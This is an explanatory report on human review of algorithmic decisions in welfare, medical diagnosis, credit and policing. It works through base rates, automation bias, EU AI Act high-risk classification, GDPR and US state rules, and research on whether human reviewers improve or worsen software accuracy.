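# High-stakes AI decisions in diagnosis, welfare, credit and public safety: what human judgement requires

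## How a score becomes a decision about a person

Hospitals, welfare agencies, lenders, police forces and courts use software to help decide what happens to people. The software takes in data about a patient, claimant, borrower or suspect and returns a score, which may be a number, such as a probability of default, or a class, such as a level of need. The organisation then acts on the score, usually promising that a person will make the final decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a person to such a process does not by itself improve the outcome. Much depends on when in the process the person is involved and whether their disagreement changes the decision.

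### One request, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives can ask for an advance, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. A machine learning model checks requests for fraud before the DWP pays them. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record, describes the process in enough detail to trace one request through it.

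The department trained the model on earlier requests and their outcomes. When a new request arrives, the benefit system sends the model the details of the claim, and the model calculates a score, which is the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that score below a threshold can go through automatically. If a request scores above it, the software flags it for checking. DWP staff then review the flagged requests, according to Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

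The flag affects the applicant before anyone looks at the file. The BBC's *Universal Credit*, a 2023 news report, said that payment stops until someone has dealt with the referral. For requests that its staff later approve, the DWP puts the median extra wait at one day. That delay is short, but these applicants asked for the money because they could not wait.

The reviewer, the employee who opens the file, reads all the available information and approves or declines the request. They do not see the score or know that the model sent the case, and the department mixes in requests from a control group, so they have no machine answer to defer to. Radiologists and police officers commonly see the software's output, which makes their task rather different. The reviewer also comes between the model and any investigator. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from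 October, the DWP said it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

If the reviewer declines the request, the claimant has received an adverse decision, meaning one that takes something from a person or refuses them something. The claimant can appeal as usual or make a new request. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter that reports around 7,000 such refusals over three years, with direct savings of under £5 million.

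People can change the outcome at several points, but not equally well. The officials who choose the training data and set the threshold affect every claimant but meet none of them. The reviewer sees one claimant and can prevent harm before it happens, while whoever hears the appeal can only undo it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual labels for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and checks overall performance. Oversight "over the loop" works at scale but reveals individual harm late.

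The decision about a person can also affect later scores. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) ends its diagram with the result of the review going back into the algorithm. The department's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct when an employee went on to refuse payment. If employees refused everything the model flagged, every flag would count as correct, and the next version would be trained on their refusals. Hiding the score from employees guards against this.

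### What the software returns in each field

In diagnosis, the output is typically a marked region on a scan or a suggested category on a standard scale such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to grade mammograms. Welfare agencies get fraud flags and, when they allocate help, categories of claimant. Between 2014 and 2019, for example, a Polish system sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support each received. Lenders get a probability that the borrower will default. Police forces get risk classes (low, moderate or high) and search results. A search of a face or fingerprint database returns a list of similar candidates, and a human examiner decides which of them, if any, is the right person. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* points out that a fingerprint list often contains close non-matches, which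 are very similar prints that belong to someone else.

These outputs differ in how easily a reviewer can check them. A radiologist can look at the scan, and an examiner can compare the two faces. A loan officer given a 9% probability of default has nothing comparable to look at, because any default lies in the future and a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The EDPS notes that reviewers of credit scores often lack a natural baseline for making their own assessment.

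### False flags, missed cases and base rates

Software of this kind can flag a case it should not have (a false positive) or miss one it should have flagged (a false negative). How many of each an organisation gets depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of all the cases it examines that have what it is looking for.

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 claims, of which 1% are wrong. That makes 1,000 wrong claims and 99,000 correct ones. The software flags 80% of the wrong claims and only 5% of the correct ones, which sounds good. But 80% of 1,000 is 800, and 5% of 99,000 is 4,950. The reviewers receive 5,750 flags, and about 14% of them are right. Six out of seven people whose files land on a reviewer's desk have done nothing wrong, while 200 wrong claims go through unseen. In general:

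share of flags that are right = (base rate × share of wrong cases flagged) ÷ (share of all cases flagged)

Overall accuracy hides this. The software in the example classifies almost 95% of claims correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example just given, and the other two use invented but plausible rates for the same software.

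| Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Wrong claims missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 950 | 14,850 | 50 | 6% |
| As in the example | 800 | 4,950 | 200 | 14% |
| Higher | 500 | 990 | 500 | 34% |

No row is correct in a technical sense, because the choice depends on how much harm each error does and who suffers it. Missing a cancer can kill the patient, while a false alarm on a card payment is mostly a nuisance. In *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (2014), the forensic psychiatrists Roychowdhury and Adshead describe a bias in how professionals weigh these harms. When a patient whom doctors rated low-risk attacks somebody, the attack becomes widely known and the doctors face an inquiry. When doctors detain a patient who would have harmed nobody, the patient suffers and nobody can see the mistake. This difference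 in consequences for the doctors pushes thresholds down.

The paper's example has 1,000 patients, a 10% base rate of violence, and a tool that correctly classifies about 90% of both the violent and the non-violent patients. The tool flags 90 people correctly and 90 wrongly. The paper compares this to tossing a coin, but that understates the tool's accuracy, because picking patients at random would be right only one time in ten. Still, half of those flagged would face restrictions needlessly. The paper also cites a calculation that, at the same base rate, a hospital using a real instrument, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, would have to detain about five people to prevent one violent act.

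Developers often prefer to quote the "area under the curve", the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.0; most tools for predicting violence score 0.7 to 0.8. The figure does not depend on the base rate, so a reviewer cannot tell from it how many of the flags are right.

Real welfare figures are similar to the invented ones. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab finding that only 21% of reviews of Universal Credit claims identify a payment error. The DWP says its advances model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. The department estimates that at most £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced, or 7.5%, was lost to fraud and error. If the share of requests that are fraudulent or wrong is similar,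 which is only a rough guess, fewer than one in four of the model's flags is correct.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) holds that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not fit for deployment. Taken strictly, this would rule out most screening. A more workable reading is that fitness depends on what a flag leads to. An agency can tolerate six false flags in seven if each flag starts a quick and neutral check, but not if it stops somebody's income.

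### Automation bias and structured judgement

The reviewer has the hard job of clearing most of the flags while still catching the few that are right. The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking enough. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, uses an established definition in which the machine's cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because no alert appeared. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep overseers aware of this tendency.

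As a result, officials can open a case, see "high risk", and confirm it without assessing the case themselves. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated. Such a review is easy to recognise because its record contains only what was already in the software's output.

Telling staff to trust their instincts instead is a weak remedy. Psychiatrists did this for decades, using what is called unstructured clinical judgement, in which each clinician weighs whatever seems relevant. This is quick and lets clinicians attend to the individual, but judgements vary from one clinician to the next, and clinicians, like everyone else, tend to overlook evidence that does not fit what they already believe.

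Structured judgement is human judgement that follows a set procedure, with defined factors, evidence for each, a fixed order and recorded reasons. The most developed form is the structured professional judgement that psychiatrists use to assess the risk of violence. As Roychowdhury and Adshead describe it, the assessor first collects full background information and then rates each item on a fixed list as absent, partly present or present. The items come from research, and each has a written definition so that different assessors interpret it the same way. The assessor may add factors particular to the case. The assessor then explains in writing how these factors could combine to produce harm, to whom and over what period. This step distinguishes the method from a checklist. The assessor rates the risk as low, medium or high and draws up a plan only after writing this explanation.

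In a structured review of the flagged advance, the reviewer might check identity, address and household circumstances in turn, record the evidence on each, and decide only at the end. The claimant could later dispute any single finding, whereas a decision based only on a score or a hunch would give them no findings to dispute.

Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer the method mainly on ethical grounds and concede that it is not necessarily more reliable or valid than a purely statistical tool. They consider it harmful and unethical to fill in the list without the explanation. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* records another criticism, that assessors combine the factors informally, which lets intuition back in at the final step. But formulas can also produce odd results when nobody questions them. One statistical approach to violence found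 that people who had killed a woman reoffended less than people who had killed a man, so having killed a woman could count in an offender's favour. An assessor who had to explain how each factor leads to harm would probably question that one.

### Fixed rules, data matching and learned models

Several of the best-known failures in this field involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and Britain's tax authority, HMRC, compared Child Benefit records with airline travel data. Both are examples of data matching, which compares records from two databases and reports the differences. In a rule-based system, people write the rules, such as opening an enquiry if a claimant has been abroad for more than twelve weeks. A learned model derives its weights from past cases.

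An official or a judge can look for faults in a written rule by reading it and asking whether it is lawful. Nobody wrote the weights of a learned model, so somebody has to test the model on cases, and test it again after each retraining.

The difference matters much less to the reviewer. Either way, they receive a result that looks authoritative, often without the reasoning behind it, and have limited time to check whether the underlying record is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers first observed automation bias with ordinary automated systems, in settings such as aviation. Lyell and colleagues found it with simple pop-up alerts. Medical students missed a prescribing error in 49% of cases without alerts and in 78% when the alerts were faulty.

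### What the four fields have in common

A missed tumour, a refused mortgage, a stopped benefit or a wrongful arrest can change the course of a life. The people affected are also badly placed to object. Many do not know that software played any part, and when they do, the organisation may refuse to explain. The DWP, for example, is testing a model to select claims for review but withholds some of its criteria because it says disclosure would help fraudsters. A detained psychiatric patient who disputes a risk rating is arguing with professionals who may already consider him unreliable.

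A high volume of cases makes careful review even harder. Organisations buy scoring software because they have more cases than their staff can handle, and careful review takes up the staff time the software was meant to save.

The errors also repeat, so one bad design choice can harm far more people than one careless official. When HMRC extended its travel-data scheme in August 2025, it dropped an early check against payroll records that the pilot had included. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the rollout suspended payments to an initial 23,794 claimants, and over 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning. A reviewer with a single file would have seen one parent with a strange travel record, because the repeated error shows only across many files. Since the errors had a shared cause, HMRC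 could also fix much of the problem at once by restoring the check and automatically reinstating some of the payments.

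## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

In the European Union, "high-risk" is a legal category under the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act places duties on the provider, which develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, and on the deployer, which uses the system in its own decisions. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system complies with the Act and register the system; the deployer must tell people that it uses AI in decisions about them and assign competent staff to oversee the system. A hospital or welfare agency should establish whether a system is high-risk before designing a review, because the classification determines how much of that review is compulsory.

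The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the Commission published for consultation on 19 May. It is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by October 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. The vendor expects regulators to start from the guidelines when they judge a classification.

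Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as intended. A deployer can also change the classification. A welfare office that sets up an off-the-shelf chatbot to judge who qualifies for a benefit can legally become its provider, with all the provider's duties.

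### Before the first step: banned uses and ordinary software

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of AI. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. Three matter most to police forces: predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, and identifying people live in public places by their faces or other biometric features.

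Two of these bans are only partial. The Act forbids crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits, but allows software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. Police may use live identification to look for missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or find suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

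The software must also count as AI. The Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, and its preamble leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. A data-matching scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the Act if an EU agency ran it today, even though it would do claimants the same harm.

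### Step one: regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

Diagnostic software usually meets both conditions. The EU's medical device regulation generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. Software that only books appointments is not a medical device, so it does not meet the first condition.

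*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended this route in July 2026. Components used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, gives an example of this exception from the Commission's draft. A program that tunes a household gas appliance to save fuel is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a fault could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning.

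The AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices, whereas the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the sector's own law will set most of the rules. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit for products whose own safety law already gives equal or better protection. A scan-reading tool will remain high-risk, but its provider may have fewer separate duties as a result.

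### Step two: listed uses

Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which names eight broad areas and specific uses within each. Software in one of these areas that has no listed use is not high-risk under Article 6(2). The European Commission draws the boundaries for benefits, credit and insurance as follows.

| Area | High-risk | Outside the listed use |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits and services | Judging eligibility; granting, cutting, stopping or reclaiming a benefit; ranking applicants for social housing or home care | Sending an application to the right office; tax remission |
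| Credit | Judging whether a person can and will repay; producing a credit score | Detecting financial fraud; valuing collateral; scoring companies |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing a person's risk; setting premiums | Handling claims; car and home insurance |

A credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A credit agency's system is covered even if another company makes the lending decision. But the draft excludes credit it considers inessential, such as premium credit cards and travel loans.

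Annex III also lists software that classifies emergency calls, triages emergency patients, or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances. In policing, the list includes tools that profile people during investigations, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or assess a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim. The biometric uses are remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that "remote" excludes cases where people knowingly present themselves to a sensor, for example to open a door.

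Whether a fraud-detection tool is high-risk depends on the area in which it is used. In the Commission's example, software flags a benefit application and a case handler then decides whether it is fraudulent. The software is high-risk because a flag can lead to "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". A tool that flags a loan application for fraud is exempt, even though the applicant may also face delay or refusal. Life and health insurance have no such exemption, but a fraud tool that is truly separate from the pricing system is still not high-risk.

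The draft's insurance chapter cites the Act's preamble as saying that fraud detection in general should not be high-risk, which contradicts the draft's own benefits example. A welfare agency would be unwise to rely on the general statement, because the benefits example describes its situation almost exactly.

### Step three: the exemption, and why scores rarely qualify

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system does not materially influence decisions. The system must do one of four things:

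- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption from high-risk status applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The Commission wants all four exemptions read narrowly. Software that translates a benefit application can qualify, as can software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. That condition is hard to maintain, since a summary saves time only if the handler reads less of the original.

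A chatbot that gives the handler an applicant's age can also be exempt from the high-risk category, but not if it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Predicting who will default or commit fraud is clearly profiling, though simply recording people's ages may not be. Almost any system that scores named people therefore remains high-risk, even if the score plays only a small part in the decision.

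Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by promising that a person will make the final decision. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. A reviewer's role can, however, help to show that a task is merely preparatory. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an organisation that could avoid the category by promising oversight would also avoid the rules that make oversight effective.

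### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from August 2026 and to products from August 2027. The European Union used the Omnibus to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

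Systems already in use get further relief. If a lender introduces a scoring model before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the model's design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the unchanged design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would reduce errors.

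Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A welfare claimant flagged by an existing system may therefore have to wait until 2030 for the Act's full protection.

### Solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has a separate test that depends heavily on human involvement. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest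 the decision. Article 22 covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as learned models. Police forces work under a separate directive with a similar restriction.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply a score without any real influence on the result, even if one of them signs it off. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which treated a credit agency's score as itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

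The British check on benefit advances shows why an organisation should test each stage separately. An employee reads the whole file without seeing the score and can approve the payment, so any refusal appears to have meaningful human involvement. But the flag delays the payment before that employee opens the file. A median delay of one day may not be significant enough to count as an automated decision. If an agency stopped someone's income for weeks because of a flag, it would find it much harder to argue that no automated decision had taken place.

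Human review can take an EU agency's decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a capable reviewer has real control over each case, but the agency's software remains high-risk under the AI Act. If reviewers merely confirm the score, the agency must meet its obligations under both laws.

Britain is outside the AI Act, though British providers that sell into the EU must follow it. In February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The larger change is that organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data, though not the new "recognised legitimate interests" basis. They must inform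 the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender can therefore automate refusals more freely than a British hospital can automate treatment decisions. For most other decisions, protection has shifted from limits on automation to remedies afterwards, which help only people who notice the decision and have time to challenge it.

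### The United States: sectors and states

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act's list, and federal law works by sector. Credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an applicant, and the Food and Drug Administration regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. Rules on police use of face recognition vary between states and cities.

Colorado came closest to the European model. Under its 2024 AI law, a system was high-risk if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The list did not include policing. A system could still be high-risk if a person made the final decision, because its score could be a substantial factor in that decision.

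In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and lawmakers later discussed a narrower replacement. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the law and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A lender or hospital with customers in Colorado should check which text is in force before relying on the 2024 definitions.

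California takes an approach closer to the GDPR. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about lending and health care. For a decision to count as having human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that meets these conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions, but in the EU, having such a reviewer would not change the system's class.

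### Four systems classified

A program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms is high-risk under the product route because it is a medical device whose output informs a diagnosis, and its class normally requires an outside assessment. This is true even if a radiologist reads every scan. The duties apply from 2 August 2028.

Suppose an EU welfare agency used a fraud model like the British one for advances. This would be a listed use, because a flag affects whether and when the claimant gets the benefit. The model also predicts a person's behaviour, which is profiling, so no exemption would be available. It would therefore be high-risk even if staff reviewed the flags carefully.

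A police search that compares a face from recorded CCTV footage with a database is remote biometric identification. It falls under Annex III, not the ban on live identification, even if an examiner checks the candidate matches.

The borderline case is a lending program that checks loan applicants' bank statements for forgery and also uses them to estimate whether each applicant can afford the repayments. The fraud exception applies only if fraud detection is the main intended use. According to the draft, a pure forgery detector stays exempt even if the lender later uses its result when assessing creditworthiness. But the draft also treats connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so splitting the program in two might not help. Because the affordability estimate is itself an assessment of creditworthiness, a provider should treat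 the combined program as high-risk unless it can show that the estimate is incidental.

### Is the list too broad or too narrow?

Lawmakers chose these uses because a wrong decision can cut people off from things they need. According to the Act's preamble, people who apply for public assistance typically depend on it and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority. A credit score can determine whether someone gets housing, electricity or a telephone contract, as well as a loan. The European Commission also defends the list's limits, arguing that a closed list spares most software in these areas the cost of compliance and lets providers know in advance whether their systems count as high-risk.

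Critics who find the high-risk category too broad point to general-purpose software. Hogan Lovells call the draft's approach to it "a very significant expansion", because loose marketing could make ordinary chatbots high-risk. Data Protection Report adds that the draft seems not to give a general exemption to systems that pose no significant risk but meet none of the four conditions. EU lawmakers accepted part of the criticism when they narrowed the definition of a safety component. However, William Fry's analysis on Mondaq concludes that the Commission resisted pressure for a broad reading. The two firms are mostly looking at different things, since William Fry's example is consumer smart-home appliances, and the draft can be narrow on products but broad on chatbots.

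The argument that the list is too narrow seems stronger for the people in this report's four fields. Software that decides whether a private health insurer pays for a treatment counts as claims handling, so it falls outside the insurance entry, even though a refusal may matter more to a patient than a higher premium. A public authority's software for the same kind of decision would probably fall under the benefits entry. Systems built on fixed rules are not covered at all, despite their record in welfare. The provider also makes the first judgement on whether its own system is exempt, and it saves money if the system is.

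Colorado's "substantial factor" test would cover more of these cases because it was based on the system's effect on the decision, but it left organisations less certain whether the law applied to them. The EU instead has a list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission must review every year and can extend without a full new law, so insurance claims could still be added.

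## How often people catch an algorithm's mistakes

Legislators who require human oversight usually assume that reviewers will recognise and correct wrong outputs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared that assumption with the research. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

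Green found that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions encourage token sign-offs. Letting people use their discretion does little better, because in most studies they were poor at telling the software's good advice from bad and usually made the decision worse when they departed from it. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were.

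Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight go further and require reviewers to have the authority to disagree with the software, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. American judges can already overrule risk scores, and Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain people whom the tool would release. Explanations meant to help people understand the software have led them to trust its wrong recommendations more. Automation bias, which keeps reviewers from weighing all the relevant information, persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

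Green also argues that human oversight policies do harm by making poor software acceptable. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion". When something goes wrong, managers and vendors can blame the employee who made the final decision. Green's examples show that officials can use oversight as cover, but not how often they do.

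Green's remedy is to require an agency to publish a report justifying an algorithm before using it in high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses outright, including face recognition by police. For others, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm performs in rigorous, open tests. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing lay volunteers first and then the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report, and the agency would monitor overrides after launch.

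In a policy brief on the AI Act, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately than public servants, and he would rely mainly on a well-tested algorithm for decisions that need little discretion. For other decisions, his default is an official working without software, and he does not require the official to pass any test. An agency whose staff already decide badly could therefore carry on as before.

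### People and software together, and each alone

The largest body of evidence comes from experiments that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

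People working with software outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the software alone, whichever was better. The loss was 0.27 in tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as someone reviewing a flag does. Tasks that involved creating something open-ended showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

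The averages combine two very different results. The combination outperformed both people and software when people were the better of the two, with a gain of 0.46, but adding a person when the software was better lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the software alone.

Working with software can make people more accurate than the software alone, or less. One team tested this using the same interface and equally accurate software for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.

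This evidence applies directly to human review, because in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. But results varied enormously between experiments, and the tasks researchers picked may not resemble real work, so the average is a poor predictor of results in any particular office.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, yielding 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever of people or AI did better alone, or 0.20 below with outlying experiments excluded. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the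 earlier analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of papers.

An agency may truthfully report that its staff make better decisions with a new tool, even though the tool would have done better without them. The only way to find out is to measure the performance of the staff alone, the tool alone, and the two together.

### When a review reduces errors

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose software gives yes-or-no answers and errs in share e of cases. Reviewers correct share d of its errors and wrongly reverse share f of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

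e − (e × d) + ((1 − e) × f)

Review therefore helps only when e × d exceeds (1 − e) × f.

If software errs in 5% of 10,000 cases, it produces 500 errors and 9,500 correct outputs. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors correct 200 of them. If they also reverse 3% of the correct outputs, they add 285 errors. The total rises from 500 to 585, or from 5% to 5.85% of cases.

| Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs reversed (f) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
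|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 60% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 40% | 1% | 200 | 95 | 395 |

If reviewers reverse 3% of correct outputs, they break even when they catch 57% of the errors. If they catch 40% of the errors, they break even when they reverse about 2.1% of correct outputs. An organisation would often find it easier to cut the share of correct outputs reversed by one percentage point, for example by requiring firm evidence for an override, than to raise the share of errors caught by 17 percentage points.

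If the software errs in 5% of cases, review reduces errors only when the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. The threshold is three times at an error rate of 25% and 99 times at 1%, so more accurate software is harder to improve by review. Reviewers with the rates in the first row would reduce errors if the software were wrong in more than about 7% of cases.

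In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from a language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases. Rejecting it corrected an error in 9.7% of all cases and created one in 20.8%.

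Participants therefore rejected about 39% of the wrong advice (d) and about 28% of the right advice (f). They were only 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, and they needed to be three times as likely just to match the model's accuracy. Their review lowered accuracy from the model's 75% to about 64%. At those rejection rates, review would have improved accuracy only if the model had been wrong in more than 42% of cases.

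The formula also shows that checking helps more where errors are concentrated. In the earlier example of benefit claims, 4,950 of the 5,750 flags (86%) were wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the wrong flags and wrongly dismiss 3% of the right ones would clear 1,980 innocent claimants and let 24 wrong claims through. These reviewers can therefore do a lot of good by checking only flags, even though they do damage when they check every claim. They would still never see the wrong claims that the software missed.

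### Why reviewers miss errors and add new ones

Automation bias mainly lowers d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 200 sound outputs in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

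Distrust has the opposite effect and raises f. Green cites experiments published by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, in which people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it still outperformed a human forecaster. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. People can also reject correct advice when no earlier mistake has put them off. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

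A reviewer who distrusts an algorithm catches more of its errors by rejecting more of its outputs, whether right or wrong. A rise in overrides therefore doesn't prove that review has improved, because reviewers may be rejecting a larger share of correct outputs as well as incorrect ones.

Fatigue depends on workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) compares the time reviewers have with the time they need, which is the number of cases multiplied by the time a proper review takes. If an office has 1,000 cases a week and each needs 15 minutes, it needs 250 hours of review time. With only 125 hours, staff must either skip half the cases or give each one half the time it needs, and both lower d.

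Managers may not notice, because they see only the errors that reviewers catch. In the example of 10,000 cases, suppose overwork cuts d from 40% to 20%. The number of corrected errors in the log drops from 200 to 100, which makes the software look as if it has improved, while uncorrected errors rise from 300 to 400.

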